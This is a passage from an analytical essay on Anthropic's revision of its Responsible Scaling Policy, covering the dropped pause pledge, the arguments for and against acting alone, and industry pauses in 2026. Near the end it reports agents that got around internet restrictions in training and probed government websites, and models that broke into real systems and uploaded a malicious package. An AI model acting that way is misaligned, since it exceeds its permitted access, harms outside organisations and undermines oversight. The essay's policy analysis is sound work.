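| Do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 security and a written case that it has dealt with the risk of misaligned goals |
| Dramatically speed up AI progress | At least ASL-4 security, against theft by states |

A model would cross the last threshold if it led to two years' growth in effective training compute in one year, at the rate seen between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that the computing power used in training grew about 4.2 times a year in that period, while better algorithms multiplied its effect by 2.8 a year and later improvements to trained models by 3. The combined rate was 4.2 × 2.8 × 3 ≈ 35 times a year, so two years of growth came to 35² ≈ 1,200 times, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

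Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution, without being certain that it needed them.

### The pause clause before and after

Under version 2.2, if the ASL-3 safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use equally effective interim measures, such as blocking some of a model's answers. If these failed, it had to replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the model's weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

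Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones and endangered the world by doing so. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger, including the danger from its own models, and press the US government to act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do.

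| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must hold back | Its safeguards do not match a model's capabilities | It has clear evidence that it is well ahead, or strong evidence that all competitors at the same level have contained the risk |
| When it may continue | It has adequate safeguards | It can make a strong case that the risk is contained, loses its lead, or matches its competitors' precautions |
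| If a competitor is careless | It might lower its safeguards, as an exception | It has no duty to delay |

The old rule required Anthropic to add safeguards when it was in doubt about a model, whereas the new rule frees it from the duty to delay when it is in doubt about competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to be sure about them.

The promise that depends on competitors' precautions is especially unlikely to apply, because one careless company is enough to cancel it. If each of five competitors independently had an 80% chance of being able to show that it had contained the risk, all five would succeed only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

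Both promises also cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If a model could help an expert team create a new biological weapon, Anthropic would not have to delay unless the model was also highly capable in this sense.

### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry go further and secure its models against even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own.

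The company also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. The goals are not binding, although Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them simply because it cannot meet them. By April 2026, Anthropic had met two of them by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both are useful, but starting research projects is much easier than making a model secure.

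Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous it thinks its models are and whether their benefits justify the risk. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models would be dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on changes to the policy. Version 3.0 of the policy requires an outside review only if a report covers highly capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public copy. An amendment in April allowed the Trust to request a review in other cases.

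### The pressure not to find danger

Holden Karnofsky helped design the original policy and later led the work on version 3.0. In a passage Gallagher quotes, he describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If staff had concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, Anthropic would have had to slow down or stop at great cost, and Karnofsky thought the public would gain little from it. He does not believe the company made unreasonable judgments under this pressure, but he wanted to remove it. GovAI's independent analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes the same incentive and notes that it could lead to a misleading picture of the risk.

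Such pressure could easily affect judgments of risk because the tests did not settle how high the risk was. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were also ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

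Karnofsky also thought that the higher standards were too hard to reach to motivate anyone. Staff across the company had worked hard to meet ASL-3, which was difficult but possible. To prepare for ASL-4, they seemed to have a choice between measures that were unlikely to succeed and ordinary gradual improvements. He concluded that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Acemoglu and Jackson's model has a similar result: people may comply with a cap that is lowered in small steps when they would not comply if it dropped suddenly.

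He also warned that people who have to implement a safeguard they find unreasonable may follow its wording but neglect its purpose. This is close to a conflict between a rule and working norms, but he describes it as a general danger of strict policies and does not identify any engineers who did this.

Karnofsky saw the policy at work from inside, but he is also defending a change that he had pushed for. Even if he is right about the pressure, Anthropic could have kept the pledge and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for reviewing its Risk Reports, and this would presumably have been an obstacle here too. Still, the pressure Karnofsky describes is a good reason to develop them quickly.

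A Risk Report can also damage a company that sells the model it describes, so some of the pressure remains. If the pledge was the main problem, Anthropic should now be more willing to say that its models have crossed a threshold.

### The argument against acting alone

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. According to Anthropic's policy, a pause by one company could also make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.

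That conclusion does not follow just because competitors would continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a competitor's has a 3% chance. The total risk is just under 4%. If Anthropic pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 3%. A pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the competitor's risk by more than about one percentage point, for example by stopping Anthropic safety research that would have made the competitor's model safer.

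This could happen, but Anthropic gives no estimate of the effect. The more dangerous Anthropic's own model is, the more good its continued work would have to do to make up for that danger.

Anthropic makes a stronger case that it could not meet the highest standards alone. It cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require government help. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but American policy moved towards growth and competitiveness instead. Anthropic says it chose not to define ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to guarantee compliance because this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

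The old footnote already allowed Anthropic to respond to a careless competitor, so it could have kept the pledge until it needed the exception. Karnofsky thought this would be worse. He expected few people to be alarmed when Anthropic invoked the exception, and he expected other companies to learn to abandon their commitments when they became inconvenient. He also argued that staff needed one realistic plan to work from. His critics could reply that an exception at least puts the burden on the company to explain why it needs one. Version 3.0 keeps part of that burden by requiring an explanation in the Risk Report, but the company no longer has to set aside a rule to continue.

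### The critics' case

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard policies like Anthropic's "once they become inconvenient". According to Gallagher, who quotes them, they reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns, so even a company founded for the sake of safety would come under pressure to maximise profit. Anthropic did remove its pledge to pause, but the removal alone does not show that investors caused it.

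The change also affects whether people can rely on Anthropic's other promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi treats it as a matter of trust and objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous. Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend the policy, so readers of the full text had some warning. But Karnofsky concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself to pause, and he holds Anthropic responsible for that.

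Duffy and Eadicicco point out in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the announcement came during a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on the use of AI. The timing suggests a connection, but Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the revision for about a year.

Gallagher argues that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published to satisfy California's SB 53, defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. In her account, Anthropic supported a law that would make companies follow their safety policies, and then kept its own detailed policy outside the law's scope.

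Gallagher does not report a reply from Anthropic, but the company gives reasons in its policy for having two documents. It says that the Responsible Scaling Policy covers the measures most important for preventing catastrophes and was never meant to meet every legal duty, and that SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in its own way. These reasons justify a separate document but do not explain why that document should require less.

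Submitting the stronger policy might not have saved the pledge, since SB 53 allows companies to amend their frameworks. But it would have made the pledge legally enforceable until Anthropic changed it.

### Changing a rule instead of breaking it

Openly amending a rule has advantages over breaking it. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons, so outsiders could compare the versions and object. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, people learned only that day how the company interpreted its rule. Amending also lets a company remove a rule that does more harm than good.

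A company that can always amend a rule in time never has to break it, and a count of breaches would not include the amendments. Anthropic made a small amendment in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards. Under the new version, the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle a model's weights. Anthropic argued that theft by these few people would not significantly affect the risks in question, which may be right.

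Norm conflict and temptation are hard to separate here. Karnofsky and Kaplan openly defend the change on principle, as people do when they think obeying a rule would be wrong. If Anthropic's staff believe good safety work requires a place among the leading developers, a pledge to pause conflicts with that belief. But Anthropic stood to gain from the amendment, whereas the Namibian farmers lost money by following their norm. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards despite their cost, which suggests that it did not simply drop every expensive rule, though it also described that cost as reasonable.

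Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. This only partly meets Ostrom's principle that people affected by a rule should be able to take part in changing it, because outsiders bear much of the risk and have no vote. The Trust comes closest to representing them, but it has only a right to be consulted on amendments.

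Version 3.0 gives Anthropic's staff more information. Most of them can now read the full Risk Reports, whereas they previously received summaries of the equivalent documents. They can also report suspected breaches anonymously to someone other than the officer in charge of the policy. Anonymous reporting helps if the company breaks its rule, but not if employees think the rule itself has become too weak.

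In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which suggests that many practitioners want stricter limits than their employers have adopted. If so, engineers' working norms may not be the main obstacle to a pause. But the signatories chose to sign, so their number does not show what most engineers think. Someone could also want the whole industry to slow down and still agree with Kaplan that Anthropic should not do so alone. A confidential survey of employees could measure support for an industry-wide slowdown and for a unilateral one separately.

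### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work soon afterwards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

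OpenAI paused more work in September. The Press Trust of India attributed the decision to an agent that had got around internet restrictions during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

Anthropic's pause shows a company can stop some work without a general pledge to do so. It doesn't show that the pledge was unnecessary, because the old policy probably would not have required this pause. Under version 2.2 of that policy, Anthropic was to investigate the ability to carry out cyberattacks further, but no threshold triggered safeguards.

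The old policy also failed to reveal one of the problems. Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during tests, and it dates the earliest to January 2026, when version 2.2 was still in force. Because the company did not discover that incident until August, a pledge to pause could not have helped before then.

OpenAI's pauses are even weaker evidence that companies don't need such clauses, because its own framework still had one for models at the Critical level. By early August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its next model had reached that level in cybersecurity.

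The pauses also came after models had attacked other organisations, whereas if-then commitments are meant to trigger action before anyone is harmed. In Anthropic's most serious incident, 15 outside systems installed a malicious package that the model had uploaded. Anthropic could investigate afterwards and change its procedures, but waiting for an incident would be much worse with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

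Neither company had to stop for long while the other carried on, the situation that worried Kaplan. OpenAI came closer in late September, when Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved a model planned for release in October. But OpenAI already had another leading model on the market, so it gave up less than a company with nothing else to sell would have. Anthropic now says it supports a coordinated and verifiable way of pacing development. That fits its reason for dropping the pledge, since verification would let each company check that its competitors had slowed down too.
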